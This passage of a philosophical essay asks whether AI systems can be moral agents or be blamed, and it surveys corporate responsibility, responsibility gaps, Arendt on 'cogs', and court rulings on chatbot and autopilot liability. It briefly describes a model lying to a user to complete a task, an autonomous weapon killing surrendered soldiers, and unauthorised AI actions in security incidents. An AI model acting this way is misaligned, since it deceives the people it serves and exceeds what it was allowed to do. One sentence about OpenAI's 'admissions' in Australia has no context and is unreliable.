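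The paper is more persuasive about the responsibility of the people who set machines going. Suppose a woman starts a machine that builds a second machine, and so on for a thousand generations, until the last one builds a mousetrap. The mousetrap is the same one she might have made by hand, and she is just as responsible for it.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a weaker claim, that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. To qualify, it must be interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone chooses to observe. If a program changes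 how it plays noughts and crosses after each loss, someone who watches a hundred games sees its rules change, but a programmer who can read the code sees one fixed learning rule.

An agent's morality then depends on a threshold, such as a maximum dose for a hospital robot. The robot is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. By "evil", Floridi and Sanders mean only that the robot is a source of harm. They compare it to a dog. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and a badly trained one can destroy a sofa, and we reward or correct them without holding them morally responsible. In the same way, engineers can modify or delete a program that causes harm, even if they can't work out which person was at fault.

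Véliz objects that autonomy as Floridi and Sanders define it is too easy to have, since a tornado also carries on without human help. But a tornado doesn't adapt its rules, so it fails their third condition. Johnson's worry about losing sight of people applies more directly here, because Floridi and Sanders present it as an advantage that we need not insist on finding a responsible human. They can fairly reply that engineers should repair a dangerous program before the inquiry into who built it ends. But engineers can repair a program without calling it a moral agent, just as they repair brakes and lifts.

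Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, argues more boldly that a computer could be a candidate for moral agency. He defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to cause harm or benefit to anyone or anything whose harm matters morally. Like Davidson, he takes reasons to be states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause the act. Powers imagines a computer that kills a man called Jones. It contains representations of where Jones is, that he is to be killed, and that it should use lethal force. The computer is a candidate for moral agency if these representations cause the killing in the normal running of the program, but not if Jones dies because an electrical surge flips some switches.

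Powers doesn't require consciousness. He points out that a book has contents without being conscious, though a book doesn't do anything with them. He also asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it, since we can't look directly into other people's minds either. That is a good reply to someone who claims to know that machines have no reasons of their own, but it isn't evidence that they have any.

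The definition seems too broad. A cat that kills a mouse for fun acts from its own desires and harms something that can suffer, so it would be a moral agent. A three-year-old who hits his sister also appears to meet the definition, yet Powers says small children are not moral agents because they lack the necessary rational ability. If we also require a moral agent to be able to understand why harming others is wrong, cats and toddlers no longer qualify, and neither does the computer that kills Jones, unless it has that understanding.

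### Why companies can be to blame

When a chemical company poisons a river, people blame the company and not only its managers. Companies don't have bodies or brains, so perhaps machines don't need them to be responsible either. Peter French argued that a company's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of many people into the company's own decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the idea by studying votes. Suppose three directors must decide whether to sell a drug, and each would sell it only if it is both effective and safe.

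| | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rules require separate votes on effectiveness and safety, the company will sell the drug even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision therefore depends on the company's procedure as well as on what its directors think.

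Not everyone accepts that this makes the company an agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports Manuel Velasquez's objection that actions always originate in the members. Velasquez thinks a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because it has no conscious mind. He would presumably say the same of a computer. But anyone who blames companies has accepted that something without a single feeling mind can be responsible, and so can't excuse machines just because they lack one.

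Courtenage holds companies responsible for what they do, but not machines. He argues that designers fix the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses, so the machine is like a person someone has secretly manipulated. Founders also design a company, but its members are free people, and through them the company can depart from its design. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were general enough to leave it sufficient freedom. Trained networks make it hard to say how much freedom is sufficient. Langosco's network ran past the coin it was supposed to fetch, so its designers had not fixed its goal in the way a manipulator would. It would still be absurd to blame the network, which suggests that freedom from a designer's intentions isn't enough for responsibility.

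A company also has members who can feel ashamed of what it did, explain it to the victims and vote to change the rules. A fine affects them through their pay or shares. A machine has no members, and it holds only the money somebody put there.

### What would blaming a machine achieve?

In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings involved in blame. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes you resent him. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings "reactive attitudes", and described them as responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. R. Jay Wallace later tied blame and resentment to violated expectations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*.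 With a small child or someone suffering from a delusion, we often take what Strawson called the objective attitude. We try to manage, treat or train them, and we don't feel betrayed.

People sometimes resent machines, as when they swear at a printer, but that doesn't make the resentment appropriate. When we blame a person, we hope she will see what she did, regret it and act differently. A language model will usually apologise as soon as someone complains, and it may do better for the rest of the conversation. But in ordinary use the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the next day it may make the same mistake with another customer and apologise again. Developers can retrain the model or, as Floridi and Sanders suggest, delete it, but both responses again take the objective attitude towards it.

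Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. Exact copying also makes punishment difficult. Suppose thousands of copies of a model are running and one of them cheats a customer. Ending that conversation would not affect the model, since the other copies use the same weights. Deleting the weights would destroy thousands of copies that cheated nobody, though any of them might have done so in the same circumstances. A reward signal, like those Turing proposed for his child machine, can make a future version less likely to cheat, but "punishment" in that sense does not imply guilt.

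Future machines might be different. Dennett thought we could hold HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, responsible because it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, which the computers of 1997 could not. Strawson's account also suggests asking whether a machine could show someone ill will rather than merely harm them. A model that lies to a user to complete a task may be treating her as an obstacle. If it also understood how the lie would harm her and had reasons to care, resentment would begin to make sense. The unreliable self-reports in Lindsey's experiments fall far short of that.

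### The responsibility gap

If we can't fairly blame the machine, and nobody could have predicted what it would do, there may be no one to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that the less people can control or predict a learning machine, the less we can fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

In 2007, Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might choose its own targets badly, its commander gave no order to kill prisoners, and the weapon can't be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

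AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* defines a responsibility gap as the absence of anyone who can be held to account, and separates it from cases in which several people made mistakes and it is hard to establish who did what. The Therac-25 was a case of the second kind, which writers on computing call the problem of "many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommends assuming that someone is responsible unless a careful inquiry shows otherwise.

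Critics such as Daniel Tigard deny that technology creates any gap. One reason for doubt is that people can foresee that something will behave unpredictably. A zookeeper can't know what an escaped tiger will do, but we can blame him for leaving the cage open. Similarly, the commander knew that the weapon might select the wrong target and deployed it anyway. Matthias's supporters can reply that this makes the commander guilty of recklessness, as he would be even if the weapon had made no mistake, but that nobody is guilty of killing the prisoners. John Danaher describes a related "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for the harm but find no one who deserves it.

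Harm can also occur when everyone took proper care. A well-tested drug can have a side effect that no one could have foreseen, and we usually call that a misfortune. When a machine is involved, we see a responsibility gap only if we think of the harm as something that was *done*, so that someone ought to answer for it. The gap therefore appears only if the machine is enough of an agent to do wrong but not enough of one to deserve the blame. People who think that machines are just cogs have no reason to believe in the gap, because they see the harm as either somebody's fault or an accident.

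### Arendt's question to the cog

People have also used the comparison with cogs to excuse themselves. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, presented himself at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 as a minor part of a large machine. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, accepted in her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* that we can describe a bureaucracy as a machine in which every official is replaceable. But a court tries a person and not a system, so a defendant who says he was only a cog has to explain why he became or remained one.

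The question is fair because some people had refused. Arendt was interested in those who withdrew from public life under the Nazis, sometimes at considerable risk. She thought they had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things. She also objected to the word "obedience" in politics, arguing that a child obeys but an adult who carries out orders supports the people who give them.

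For Arendt, being a cog is a position that a person accepts, so we can ask why she stayed in it, which we couldn't sensibly ask of a cog in a clock. Her argument gives no reason to blame machines or to excuse people who hide behind them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby ships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but they didn't dispute the mistake because they trusted the *Vincennes*'s sophisticated computer system. They could still have objected, and someone who says today that "the algorithm decided" can likewise expect to be asked why she let it decide.

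Language models complicate this slightly because they refuse some requests. Developers train them to, but training alone doesn't make a refusal worthless, since parents also train children to refuse things. The important difference is that Arendt's refusers expected to remember what they had done and be troubled by it, while a model that begins every conversation afresh won't remember what it did. Giving it a memory would meet part of her description, but Véliz's question of whether the memory could trouble it would remain.

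### How courts assign liability

Courts have had to decide who pays for a machine's mistakes without first settling whether the machine can be responsible. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. The rules on another page of the website didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found the airline negligent, since it was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including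 interest and fees.

The tribunal only had to ask whether the airline owed Moffatt accurate information and had taken reasonable care to provide it, which did not require a theory of agency. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies a similar approach to other kinds of harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Liability is not automatic, since defendants may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law would work equally well if AI systems turned out to be agents.

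Two other American cases also concerned the responsibility of people and companies, not of software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man said that software made by Workday had unfairly screened him out of more than a hundred jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed his claim to proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Similarly, OpenAI made the admissions in Australia in October 2026 over the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

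AI agents that combine parts from several companies will make such cases harder. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests tracing responsibility with the principle that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else. Whoever receives a result and can refuse it is responsible for accepting it. If a language model recommends deleting a database, the surrounding program is responsible for acting on the recommendation, and the program's owner is ultimately responsible. This is useful advice for engineers, who can use it to decide where to put a check. As a rule for courts, it may favour suppliers too much, because ordinary customers often can't tell that a result is dangerous. Burgess also imagines that the law might treat AI agents first as artefacts, later as something like minors, and eventually as responsible individuals.

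Fourie explains how the law could move in that direction without making any claim about morality. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties, and a newborn baby has it. Legal agency is the further ability to change rights and duties by acting, for example by signing a contract. A company has both, whether or not Velasquez's objection holds. Fourie thinks the law may need a category of individual, non-human legal agents for cases in which nobody can trace an AI system's actions to particular people. He notes that nobody had yet attributed the unauthorised actions in the security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic to any company or developer.

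Such a category would need limits. If an AI system could be liable in its own name but owned nothing, it couldn't pay its victims, and its makers would regain the excuse that AB 316 took away. Lawmakers could require owners to insure the system or set money aside for claims, which would make the arrangement similar to an existing one for ships. In many countries, someone with a maritime claim can bring it against the ship itself, and a court can have the ship seized and sold to pay the debt, although nobody thinks the ship has done anything wrong.
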